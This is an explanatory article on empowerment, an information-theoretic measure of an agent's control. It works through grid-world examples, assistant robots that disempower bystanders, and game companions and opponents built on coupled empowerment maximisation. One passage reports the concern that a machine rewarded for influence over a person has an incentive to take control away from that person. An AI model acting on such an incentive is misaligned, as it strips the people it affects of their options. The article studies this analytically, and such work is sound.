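# Measuring when one agent's actions reduce another agent's control in shared environments

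## How an agent's control over its surroundings is turned into a number

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will perceive next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines, and is measured in bits. An agent has high empowerment if its actions can bring about many situations that it can tell apart, and zero empowerment if all its possible actions lead to the same situation. Because empowerment can be calculated without knowing what an agent wants, researchers also apply it to other agents' options. They have built game characters and robots that widen or narrow those options, and since 2025 they have used drops in empowerment to measure harm to people whom a machine was not serving.

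In a hypothetical storeroom with a floor of square cells, an assistant robot works for one person, the user, who is standing in a one-cell alcove with a heavy box blocking the only exit. A second person is standing at the closed end of a corridor one cell wide. The robot moves the box into the corridor, two cells from the second person. The user can now walk out, but the second person can take only one step. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied simulated assistants in small grids like this one in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They call the second person a bystander, meaning someone who shares the space but whom the assistant does not serve.

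### From actions to bits

The *state* is where each agent and the box are at one moment. An *action* is something an agent can do in one time step. The bystander has three actions (step forward, step back, wait), and a step into a wall or the box leaves them where they were. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead one looks for the effects of the actions. In this example, the horizon is three steps and the bystander perceives only their own position.

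Information theory expresses uncertainty as *entropy*,

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)),

which is 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes, 1 bit for two and 0 for a certainty. *Mutual information* is the part of the uncertainty about Y that disappears when one learns X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Engineers use it to rate communication lines, or channels. A sender puts in a signal X, a receiver gets Y, and a table of probabilities p(y|x) describes the line between them. How much gets through depends partly on the sender, since someone who always sends the same signal conveys nothing over even a perfect cable. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by assuming the best possible use of the line:

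C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's surroundings as such a channel, with the agent at both ends. The agent puts in a sequence of n actions and reads the result off its own sensor n steps later. Its empowerment in state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Oₙ | s),

where Oₙ is the observation after n steps.

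In the corridor, each action sequence has one certain result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final position. That entropy is largest when all reachable positions are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Before the robot moves the box, the bystander has 3³ = 27 action sequences but can end in only four cells, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the box two cells away, they can end in only two cells, which gives 1 bit. If the robot had put the box right next to the bystander, all 27 sequences would end in the same cell, which gives 0 bits. The robot's help therefore raises the user's empowerment above the 0 bits they had in the alcove but lowers the bystander's by 1 bit. When every result is certain, each lost bit halves the number of outcomes an agent can choose from.

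Klyubin and colleagues' first example was also a grid with a box. Their agent can move in four directions or wait. On an empty plane it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 cells in five steps, which is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. A fixed box lowers the figure for nearby cells, but to no less than 5.86 bits, because an agent in the open can walk around it. A box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because each different final position of the box counts as a further outcome. This gain disappears if the agent's sensor does not detect the box.

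So empowerment counts only the control that an agent can perceive. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a second 2005 paper by the same three researchers, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The same rule applies to losses. Anyone who measures harm to a bystander this way has to decide what the bystander can sense, and damage to anything else counts as zero.

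Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a general drive that could guide animals and robots when they have no particular task, and they summed it up as keeping one's options open. The standard survey, *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), already describes work by Philippe Capdepuy on several agents whose empowerment depends on one another. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton programmed a game companion to raise the player's empowerment along with its own (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, 2016). Du, Tiomkin and colleagues applied the idea to assistants and tested it with real users (*AvE*, 2020).

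### What an agent could do and what it does

The definition takes a maximum over action probabilities because a bystander who happens to stand still all afternoon can still use the corridor. Klyubin and colleagues imagined an agent with "free will", which may pick any sequence of actions regardless of its habits. The maximum also makes the number causal, because capacity presupposes that the agent sets its actions freely. Mutual information alone is symmetric, and a habit can create it without any influence. If the bystander walks towards the exit whenever they hear the lunch bell, their actions will match the ringing that follows, though they do not control the bell. The action probabilities that reach the maximum don't predict what the agent will do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human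 Power*, describe them as a device for scoring the state.

Much recent work on assistants drops the maximum over action distributions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions and the future states while both the person and the robot follow particular policies. Yang and colleagues use the same quantity for users and bystanders. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it requires only samples of behaviour, not a search for the best distribution of actions. It can never exceed empowerment in the same setting because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the actual behaviour is one of the candidates over which the maximum is taken.

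The corridor shows how much the choice between the two can matter. The table gives the three-step figures, in bits, for the same box under three ways of treating the bystander's behaviour.

| Bystander's behaviour | No box in corridor | Box two cells away | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice (empowerment) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, all three actions equally likely (effective empowerment) | 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
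| Always steps forward (effective empowerment) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bystander in the last row is trying to leave and ends up two cells short of where they would have been, but effective empowerment does not change. The bystander always takes the same actions, so those actions carry no information either before or after the box arrives. Low effective empowerment can therefore come from the surroundings or from the person's own regular behaviour.

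*Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of a channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor readings. In the game by Guckelsberger and colleagues, the channel runs from the companion to the player. In the storeroom, suppose that the robot can leave the box at the alcove or put it in either of the two corridor cells nearest the bystander, and that the bystander always walks forward. The bystander then moves three cells, one cell or none, so the robot's transfer empowerment over them is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This also measures potential influence, so a robot that could block the corridor but never does has the same 1.58 bits. So does a robot that could only help the bystander, in three distinguishable ways.

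Van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, end the channel at the other agent's later actions instead of its sensor. They were studying coordination, where one agent should respond dependably to what another does. By this measure, the robot has 0 bits of transfer empowerment over the bystander, who steps forward whatever the robot does, even though the robot changes where the bystander ends up.

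### Losing control while every outcome stays possible

Counting reachable cells and computing empowerment gave the same answer in the corridor. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that this holds in any deterministic world, where each action has one certain result. The two measures differ when results are uncertain, and a second agent is a common source of uncertainty.

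Suppose that the bystander operates a gate with two settings, open and shut, and has one action for each. The robot uses the same gate for its own errands. With probability q it reverses the bystander's setting, at moments that the bystander cannot foresee. Information theorists call this pattern a binary symmetric channel, and MacKay, in *Introduction to Information Theory*, illustrates it with a disk drive that gets each stored bit wrong with a fixed probability. By symmetry the bystander sends most information by choosing each setting half the time, which makes the entropy of the outcome 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the choice is

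h(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)),

and the capacity is 1 − h(q), the formula that lecture slides from the University of Washington also give for a line carrying one bit at a time. If the robot never interferes, the bystander has the full bit. If it reverses 10% of the settings, h is 0.47 and 0.53 bits remain. If it reverses 50%, h is 1 and nothing remains.

A reversal rate of one in ten thus removes almost half of the control. The loss is so large because nothing about the gate shows which settings the robot reversed, and so every outcome becomes a little doubtful. At 50% the gate still stands open half the time and shut half the time. A list of reachable states would be as long as before, but the bystander's choice no longer makes either state more likely. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, accordingly give two conditions under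 which empowerment is zero: all actions lead to the same sensor state, or they lead to a random one. (At a rate of 100% the full bit comes back, because a bystander who knows the pattern can simply choose the opposite setting.)

Yang and colleagues base part of their case for empowerment on this difference. Relative reachability, one of the penalties earlier researchers proposed for AI side effects, measures whether states remain accessible. Yang and colleagues argue that such a measure would not change if an assistant weakened a bystander's influence without closing off any state. The gate example supports their argument against measures that only list possible states, but not against every alternative to empowerment. A measure of how reliably the bystander can get the gate open when they want it open would also fall, from certainty to one half.

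The same reasoning works for continuous movement. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models every other agent's actions as interference on the channel from an agent's actions to its own future states, which lowers the channel's capacity.

Most published calculations are "open-loop", meaning they assume the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and looks only at the end. This assumption can make such losses look worse than they are, because a person who sees that the robot has reversed the gate may have time to set it again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and the result is never lower than the open-loop figure.

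### The comparison behind a claim of disempowerment

A low number does not by itself mean that somebody took control away. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found five-step values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits depending on the cell, so an agent can lose two bits by walking into a dead end alone. To attribute a loss to another agent, one has to hold the first agent and the starting state fixed and vary only how the other agent behaves. Write E(s | π) for the bystander's empowerment in state s when the robot follows policy π. The robot enters the calculation through the channel, because one averages over what it might do:

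p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(r | s) p(s′ | s, a, r),

where a is the bystander's action, r is the robot's, and the sum runs over the robot's actions. The loss is then

E(s | π_ref) − E(s | π),

where π_ref is a reference policy such as doing nothing, and a different reference can give a different answer. In the storeroom, s is the moment before the robot touches the box. If the reference is to leave the box at the alcove, the loss is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Yang and colleagues apply the same kind of subtraction to effective empowerment, added up over whole episodes.

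The result also depends on where the probabilities come from. *Active Inference* (2026) calls it objective empowerment if they come from how the world really works, and subjective empowerment if they come from the agent's own beliefs. A bystander who has not yet noticed the box still has 2 bits of subjective empowerment. An assistant that estimates a bystander's options relies on its own model of both the room and the bystander, and can be wrong about either.

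### Why exact figures stop at short horizons

An agent with k actions has kⁿ sequences of length n. With the five actions of the grid world, that makes 3,125 sequences at five steps, about 9.8 million at ten and about 95 trillion at twenty. In a deterministic world, one can avoid checking every sequence by keeping a list of the distinct states reached so far and ignoring the many routes to each. In a noisy world, one needs the outcome probabilities for every sequence, as well as a method such as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. This algorithm starts with all sequences equally likely, shifts weight towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the result settles. A second agent adds its own possible actions at every step.

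Researchers have mostly calculated an agent's control by looking only a short way ahead or by approximating. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave their game companion a default look-ahead of two of its own turns. Yang and colleagues estimated three-step values from simulated runs. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues tried only a sample of the action sequences. This misses some reachable outcomes, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

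A short horizon can hide a loss of control. One step ahead, the bystander in the corridor can stay or move one cell whether or not the box is there, and so has 1 bit in both cases. The box reduces the bystander's score by 0.58 bits at two steps, by 1 bit at three steps and, if the corridor is long enough, by 2 bits at seven steps. A very long horizon can hide the differences between positions. Salge and colleagues observe in their survey that with a horizon of 100 steps in a 10 × 10 maze, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell, including dead ends, receives the same score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

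## A game companion that protects the player's options

Guckelsberger and colleagues built a game character that defends a player, follows the player from room to room and, in one scene, dies in the player's place. They did not program these behaviours separately. The character chooses every action by one rule, *coupled empowerment maximisation* (CEM), which adds up three empowerment values and has a horizon of only two turns.

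Game designers usually write a companion's responses to specific situations by hand, so the companion fails in situations they did not foresee. The problem grows as software starts to generate levels and rules. Some earlier companions estimated what the player was trying to do. One of them, CAPIR, helped a player kill ghosts in a maze, but its designers had to specify the value of success in advance. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that needs only a model of the game and of what each character can do and perceive.

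They gave the companion three duties, in order of importance:

1. Keep the player able to go on playing, and act against anything that threatens this.
2. Support the player without getting in the way, which includes staying where it can help.
3. Preserve itself, so that it can go on helping.

None of these mentions a particular goal. The assumption is that players will generally do better with more options, whatever their goal.

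### How the companion chooses an action

The test game is a simple dungeon crawler in which the player must get through rooms and corridors to a goal while enemies attack. On each turn, a character can step in one of four directions, shoot in the direction it is facing, or wait. The player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies, who always chase or shoot at the player or the companion, whichever is nearer. A character perceives its own position, orientation and health, and the identity and relative position of any character within two cells. The player also perceives whether the game is still running, won or lost.

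The companion gives each of its possible actions a score and takes the action with the highest:

score(a) = 0.5 · Ē_player(a) + 0.2 · Ē_companion(a) + 0.3 · Ē_transfer(a),

where each Ē is an empowerment value averaged over the situations to which action a could lead.

| Term | Whose actions | Whose sensor | When the companion calculates it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player empowerment | Player | Player | At the player's next turn | 0.5 |
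| Companion empowerment | Companion | Companion | At the companion's next turn | 0.2 |
| Transfer empowerment | Companion | Player | At the companion's next turn | 0.3 |

To evaluate an action such as a shot, the companion works out how the enemies would respond and calculates the player's empowerment at the player's next turn. It then considers everything the player might do, treating all actions as equally likely, and calculates the other two values at its own next turn. Each value covers two further actions by the character in question, with the other characters moving in between.

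The weights were found by experimentation and kept the same in every scene. The player's empowerment has the largest weight, followed by the companion's influence on the player and then the companion's own empowerment, which matches the order of the duties.

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had proposed CEM a few months earlier in 2016, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, for machines that make art or music, alone or with people. Their rule for two agents has no transfer term. It gives the other agent's empowerment a weight of α and the machine's own a weight of 1 − α, and putting a minus sign before the other agent's term turns support into opposition. They ran no experiments, but they described what existing systems might do under the rule. Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba with a pianist, could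 support the pianist by playing a tune that leaves many replies open. Drawing Apprentice, a program that takes turns with a person adding lines to a picture, could leave the person only the thick brushes, as a teacher might. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider a temporary restriction like this good for the person, but their rule gives it the same minus sign as sabotage.

### Defending the player

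In the first scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion, which is facing the enemy, shoots it. The player term produces this behaviour, because a dead player has no empowerment. When calculated with the companion in other cells, the player's empowerment was highest where the companion faced the enemy at close range, or stood between the enemy and the player and took the bullet. It was lower where the companion faced the player, because the calculation allowed for the companion shooting the player.

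The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's term had a weight above zero, whatever the weights of the other two terms, and it would do so even if the enemy posed no danger to the companion. According to the paper, the companion would not "care" about the player if that weight were zero. But the transfer term should still give it some reason to keep the player alive, because that channel also ends at the player's sensor and carries nothing once the player is dead.

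The companion protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. With a horizon of two turns, it protected only a player with one health point left. A character in this game walks and shoots equally well with three health points or one, and loses all control at zero. So if death lay beyond the horizon, a wound did not reduce the player's control as measured in bits, and the companion had no reason to prevent it.

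Guckelsberger and colleagues could have lengthened the horizon, but this would have taken more computing and might have made the companion overcautious. They chose instead to make wounds reduce control, a change that they call *health-performance consistency*. If h is a character's current health and h_max its maximum, the companion calculates as though each of that character's actions worked only with probability

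γ = h / h_max.

The rest of the time, the action has the same result as waiting.

A simple example is a player who stands in the open, can step in four directions or wait, and perceives only their own position. A healthy player can reach five cells within one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of control. At half health, the player does best by choosing the four steps equally often. The final position then has 2 bits of entropy, but 1 bit comes from chance in whether the step works, leaving 1 bit of control. Without the correction, the figure would be 2.32 bits at either level of health.

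With the correction, the companion also protected the player from injury, and its map of where to shoot from became much clearer. The stated justification is that injured animals in nature lose some of their ability to act. An injured player in the game does not, so the companion now plans with probabilities that are wrong for the game. Guckelsberger and colleagues, who used the same correction in their 2018 paper on hostile characters, describe it as a way to save computation, since planning far enough ahead would capture the effect of injury anyway. They also note that the decline in ability need not be proportional to health. The designer still has to decide how much an injury reduces the player's control, because under the game's rules the player loses none until death.

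### Following the player through a corridor

The second scene has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, and the player walks from one to the other. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the first room. If we again count only positions, it can reach 13 cells in two moves from the middle of a large room, or 3.70 bits, but only five from the middle of a long corridor one cell wide, or 2.32 bits. It would therefore avoid corridors, as well as corners and walls. The player term does not make the companion follow once the player has gone, because a distant companion cannot affect the player's options, so every action scores the same on that term.

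The transfer term solves this. It is high where the companion's actions could change what the player perceives, and zero where they could not. In the simplified figures, entering the corridor lowers the companion's own empowerment by 1.38 bits, which takes 0.28 off the score at that term's weight of 0.2. To make up for this, transfer empowerment has to be 0.92 bits higher in the corridor than in the room if the transfer weight is 0.3, or 2.76 bits higher if it is 0.1. Guckelsberger and colleagues found that, with the other settings unchanged, the companion followed the player if the transfer weight was at least 0.3.

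The term maintains what they call *operational proximity*, a position from which the companion can make a difference to the player. This need not be physical closeness. A companion that could open doors from a terminal but could not fight might help the player most by staying there.

A longer horizon would make the companion less likely to avoid the corridor, because the cells it could reach would then include some of the next room. But every extra turn multiplies the number of action sequences, and checking only a random sample of them works poorly in corridors. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with a bridge that only a few very specific sequences cross, so a random sample can miss nearly everything on the other side. The paper proposes a search that concentrates on first moves that have already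 led to new states, but only for worlds without chance.

The transfer term counts what the companion could do to the player, and in this game the companion can affect the player directly only by getting in the way or shooting. The companion is therefore drawn towards the player partly by its ability to do harm, a drawback that the corridor scene does not show. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives a more general reason for concern. When two agents can both affect the same thing, more control for one can mean less for the other, so a machine rewarded for its influence over a person has an incentive to take control away from that person. The companion's rule counters this only by giving a larger weight to the player's own empowerment.

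### Staying close without blocking or fleeing

A companion that stays close can easily become an obstacle. Characters cannot walk through each other, and in the third scene the player's empowerment was lowest when the companion stood right beside them. Suppose the player is in the open and can make two moves while the companion stands still. Without the companion, the player could reach 13 cells. A companion directly to the north blocks its own cell and the one behind it, which leaves the player with 3.46 bits of empowerment. A companion on the diagonal blocks only its own cell, which leaves 3.58 bits.

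The player blocks the companion in the same way, so the player term and the companion term both push the player and companion apart, while the transfer term pulls them together. The companion settled on the diagonals where it could, and went ahead of the player or followed.

The companion also tended to run away from the player. It assumes that all six player actions are equally likely, so when it is in the player's line of fire, it predicts a one-in-six chance of being shot. If it has only one health point left, this risk lowers the expected value of its own empowerment term by a sixth, and it can avoid the loss by leaving the player's shooting range. The player in this scene had done nothing threatening, so the predicted danger came entirely from the assumption that the player acts at random.

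Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore added a *trust function*, which removes certain player actions from the companion's expectations. An action is removed if three things are true of it:

- the companion has some empowerment before the player acts;
- it would have none afterwards;
- the probability of that result is above a threshold τ.

The companion compares its empowerment immediately before and after the player's move so that it does not attribute danger from an enemy to the player. It still considers actions that are unlikely to kill it, since these might greatly benefit the player. With this correction, positions in the player's line of fire became more attractive to the companion.

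The paper presents the health correction as a convenience but some form of trust as strictly necessary. A longer horizon would not remove the problem, because it would only add turns on which a randomly acting player might shoot. The companion's empowerment depends on its model of the player, and a poor model can make a harmless person look like a hazard. The trust correction is also an assumption about the player, so a companion that leaves out every probably fatal action by the player will fail to anticipate one who does mean to kill it.

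The trust function covers only actions that would reduce the companion's empowerment to zero in a single step, so it doesn't affect the companion's estimate of lesser injuries. It also applies only to the average taken after empowerment is calculated. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted to extend it to the calculation itself. They also proposed that the companion should treat a player's action as more likely the more empowerment it brings, or learn from the player's actual behaviour.

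### When only one of them can survive

In the last scene, which has two versions, one enemy threatens the companion and another threatens the player. In the first version, the player has enough health to survive a shot, but the companion does not. The companion escapes from its own attacker and lets the player be injured. It then kills the player's attacker before that enemy can kill the player. Finally, the companion and the remaining enemy pursue each other until the companion wins. The companion's own empowerment term accounts for the escape and the last fight, and the player term accounts for the rescue.

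In the second version, the player has one health point and will die unless the companion acts immediately. The companion saves the player and dies. The player term outweighs the other two, but the paper reports this result for a player weight above 0.5, and the default is exactly 0.5.

The health correction makes the companion take injuries into account, but it also makes a badly injured player less worth saving, because it lowers that player's empowerment. Suppose that either a companion at full health or a player at half health must die, and that the survivor can carry on. The transfer term disappears in both cases. With the one-step figures from earlier, saving the player scores 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 and saving itself scores 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, so the companion sacrifices itself. At a quarter of full health, however, the player has only 0.5 bits of empowerment. Saving the player then scores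 only 0.25, so the companion saves itself and lets the player die.

### Hand-built scenes and fitted weights

Guckelsberger and colleagues designed each scene to test a particular duty, watched what the companion did and published videos of it. No human players tried the companion, and the researchers did not compare it with one that followed another rule or acted at random. Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), classes the work as a qualitative, observational vignette study. Such scenes can show that the rule can produce a behaviour and, where the researchers varied a weight, which term the behaviour depends on, but not how often the companion would help in ordinary play.

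The authors also used the same few scenes to find faults, add the two corrections and check the weights. They did not adjust the rule for each scene, which counts in its favour. But the transfer weight is the lowest at which the companion follows the player through the corridor, and the player weight is at the limit for the sacrifice, so a somewhat different map might need different weights. The authors accept that their weights might not work in another game. They suggest tuning them with automated play, or ranking the terms so that the companion considers the player's empowerment first and the others only afterwards.

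In *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Salge says the team could change the game's rules and the companion would adapt. Adaptation was the main reason for using empowerment, but the scenes in the 2016 paper all have the same rules, and the paper leaves new mechanics such as traps, door openers and shared supplies for later work.

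The scenes also do not show whether the companion helps a player win. It kept the player alive, nearby and free to move, but nobody measured whether the player reached the goal sooner or more often. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, tested CEM in thousands of games with a computer-controlled player, and supportive behaviour did not emerge.

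## A game opponent that reduces the player's options

Guckelsberger and colleagues turned the companion into an opponent by changing the sign of one weight. The opponent followed the same rule in an extended version of the dungeon game, but it favoured actions that left the player with less empowerment. It waited for the player in its own room, pushed them into lava or fired turrets at them from far away, depending on the weights and on what it could do. In one scene it healed a dying player, who stayed trapped.

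The opponent takes the action with the highest value of

score(a) = 0.5 · Ē_opponent(a) − 0.5 · Ē_player(a) + 0.1 · Ē_transfer(a).

The transfer term keeps its plus sign because an opponent can harm only a player it can affect. As in the companion's rule, the player's term refers to the player's next turn, and the other two terms refer to the opponent's next turn. The horizon is three actions instead of the companion's two.

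The player and the opponent are the only characters in this version of the game. By default they can only walk or wait, but the researchers added other abilities scene by scene, such as pushing, shooting, flying and healing. The player wins by reaching a goal tile. The opponent perceives its own position, orientation and health, as well as the identity and position of any character within three cells. It does not perceive the player's health or whether anyone has won, and winning is not part of its score.

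Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted an opponent that players would find believable and that could handle new levels and abilities, so they did not judge it by how often it won. They controlled the player character themselves and focused on the combinations of features that changed the opponent's behaviour most. Their scenes are therefore limited as evidence in the same ways as the companion scenes.

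### Waiting in one room or chasing the player

In the first experiment, a wall divides the arena into an upper and a lower room, with a narrow gap at each end of the wall. The opponent starts in the upper room and the player in the lower one. With the default weights and the ability to shoot, the opponent stayed in its room and, if the player came in, killed them with two shots. The researchers call this character an opportunist. They then doubled the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and cut the weight on the opponent's empowerment to 0.1 (a figure caption in the paper gives it as zero). This produced a "daredevil" that chased and shot at the player.

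A rough count of reachable positions suggests why the weights matter so much here. In the middle of a large room, a character can reach 25 cells in three moves, or 4.64 bits. From a gap one cell wide beside the outer wall, it can reach only 13, or 3.70 bits. Entering the gap therefore lowers the opponent's own empowerment by 0.94 bits, which reduces its score by 0.47 at the default weight but only 0.09 at the daredevil's. To offset this through the transfer term alone, the opportunist would need 4.7 more bits of influence over the player and the daredevil 0.9.

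The companion, which did enter its corridor, gives transfer empowerment more weight than its own empowerment (0.3 against 0.2). The opportunist weights them at 0.1 and 0.5, so it has much less reason to leave a roomy position.

When the researchers gave the player a ranged attack too, the opponent dodged and kept its distance. The researchers had not written any rule for dodging. The dodging follows from the assumption that the player acts randomly, which also made the companion flee.

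### Pushing the player into lava

In the second experiment, the two characters face each other on a platform surrounded by lava. Each has four health points and loses one for every time step in the lava. The opponent plans with the same health correction as the companion. Under this correction, a wounded character's actions sometimes fail, so each lost point lowers that character's empowerment.

The opponent could only walk, so it moved up to the player and got in their way. This has little effect in open space. If the opponent stands still directly beside the player, the player can reach 22 cells in three moves instead of 25, a loss of 0.18 bits.

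Once the opponent could push, it pushed the player off the platform and blocked every route the player tried to take back. Nobody had programmed this combination of pushing, lava and blocking. The lava reduces the player's health, and the blocking removes the sequences of moves that end safely on the platform. If every remaining sequence ends in death within three moves, they all lead to the same observation, so the player has zero empowerment even before dying.

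The opponent's own term also affected how it fought. In one scene, it could fly and shoot, while the player could only hit characters in neighbouring cells. It escaped over the lava when the player attacked, then came back and shot when the player turned away. In another scene, both characters could push and hit, and a tile in the middle of the platform restored health. They competed for this tile, and when the opponent had little health it took the tile, pushing the player off if necessary.

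### Healing a player who cannot escape

Guckelsberger and colleagues next let the opponent restore one health point to the player per time step. The opponent still pushed the player into the lava, but began to heal them when they were close to death. Healing restores health at the same rate as the lava removes it, so the opponent could keep the player alive with too little health to get back to the platform.

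The player's term alone would favour killing the player, because a dead player has zero empowerment, the minimum. But death also changes the other two terms. The opponent's own empowerment can be higher with a living player because the opponent perceives who is nearby and where they are, so it can move the player around and perceive them in different places, like the pushable box in the 2005 grid world. Healing also lets the opponent determine whether there will still be a player to perceive. The transfer term likewise needs a living player whose observations the opponent can change. Both terms refer to the opponent's next turn, so the player has to survive until then to contribute to them.

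Let G be the number of bits that a living player adds to the opponent's own empowerment, T the opponent's transfer empowerment over that player, and E the player's own empowerment. If α is the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, then keeping the player alive scores higher than letting them die when

α · G + 0.1 · T > 0.5 · E.

To illustrate, suppose G and T are both 1 bit at every level of health. For E, the table uses the health-corrected one-step empowerment of a player in the open who perceives only their own position. The last two columns give the resulting score compared with a dead player's.

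| Player's health | Player's empowerment (bits) | Score if α = 0.5 | Score if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2.32 | −0.56 | −0.96 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.53 | −0.17 | −0.57 |
| 2 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the default weight of 0.5 on its own empowerment, the opponent scores highest when the player is on their last health point, lower when the player is dead, and lowest when the player is healthy. It therefore has a reason to injure the player but not to kill them. With a weight of 0.1, the player's death scores highest, and in this illustration the change comes at 0.15. Guckelsberger and colleagues also found that the opponent let the player die when they reduced this weight. The player in the actual scene probably had even less than 0.5 bits of empowerment, because they could no longer get back to the platform, so keeping them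 alive would lower the opponent's score even less.

So an opponent that gives more weight to its own control is more likely to keep the player alive as a captive. The scene also shows a problem with measuring harm by the victim's empowerment alone. A captive with almost no control gets nearly the same value as a dead player, and the measure ignores every other difference between them.

### Firing turrets from another room

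The third experiment tests whether the opponent can harm a player who is far away. The player starts in a corridor at the lower right, facing three turrets. The opponent starts in an open area at the upper left, beside the tiles that trigger the turrets. A wall with two passages separates the two areas, and both characters can shoot.

The opponent stepped on the right triggers to hit the player as the player headed for the goal. Whenever the player was between two turrets' lines of fire, the opponent waited between the triggers, where it could strike soonest. The opponent's own empowerment could not guide this choice, because it covers only what the opponent perceives, but the opponent's transfer empowerment and the player's empowerment could. Players perceive their own health, so an arrow that hits the player changes what the player perceives, and the opponent's transfer empowerment was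 highest on and around the triggers whose turrets could hit the player. Being hit also reduces the player's empowerment through the health correction.

The maps of transfer empowerment from the first experiment help explain why the opponent moves to such positions. With a horizon of one step, the opponent had transfer empowerment only where the player could already perceive it. With a horizon of three steps, it also had transfer empowerment in cells from which it could move into the player's view. In the turret scene, the triggers let the opponent affect the player from across the map.

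As the player approached the goal, the opponent left the triggers and attacked directly. The opponent cannot perceive a win and its rule does not refer to one, though the attack looks like a last attempt to prevent it. Guckelsberger and colleagues attribute the attack to the goal's position near an open passage between the two areas. The player had come close enough for the opponent to gain transfer empowerment by approaching, although this exposed the opponent to return fire. When the researchers started the opponent with one health point instead of two, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance.

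A person watching this scene could easily conclude that the opponent was guarding the goal. On a map where the player could reach the goal without passing near the opponent, an opponent following the same rule might let the player win without interfering.

### 39,240 games with an automated player

Guckelsberger and colleagues planned to follow these scenes with a quantitative study, using software players so that their own play could not influence the results. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland that Guckelsberger advised, reports a test of this kind.

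The player in the thesis was a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations of the game, with more simulations for the moves that have worked best so far. It played a test game 39,240 times with three CEM characters, on 120 maps and under varying rules. The thesis compared the results with those for a character that chose its actions at random. The Finnish abstract also calls this random character a CEM character, so the three characters were probably hostile, supportive and random.

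In the hostile setting, the player scored fewer points than with the random character, as expected. The supportive setting did not produce supportive behaviour. The player and the CEM character both chose actions with different frequencies depending on the setting, so the weights influenced how the games went.

The thesis's public record contains only an abstract, which omits the author, the year, the weights, the game's rules and the size of the drop in score. The abstract mentions explanations based on individual games but does not include them. It also does not specify whether the supportive character lowered the score or had no effect on it.

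The number of games still allows a rough estimate of how small an effect the test could detect. If the three settings had equal shares, each had 13,080 games. If those games were independent, a difference in average score of about one fortieth of a standard deviation would be twice its standard error. Chance is therefore unlikely to have hidden a substantial benefit from the supportive character. But the harm done by the hostile character could have shown up clearly even if it was very small.

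### Why hindering may be easier than helping

The hostile setting, which was meant to lower the player's empowerment, also lowered the player's score, even though CEM contains no term for points. This is some evidence that a fall in empowerment can be a sign of harm. The supportive result doesn't provide similar evidence that a rise in empowerment is a sign of help.

This difference would make sense if the player could already reach what they needed. Suppose a player can reach four places, one of which holds the points. If an opponent closes off two of them at random, the player loses 1 bit of empowerment and, half the time, access to the points. If a companion opens four new places, the player gains 1 bit, but they could already reach the points. Losing a bit can therefore matter a great deal even when gaining one doesn't matter at all. The gained bit would matter if the points were in one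 of the new places, as they might be in a game that the player cannot win alone.

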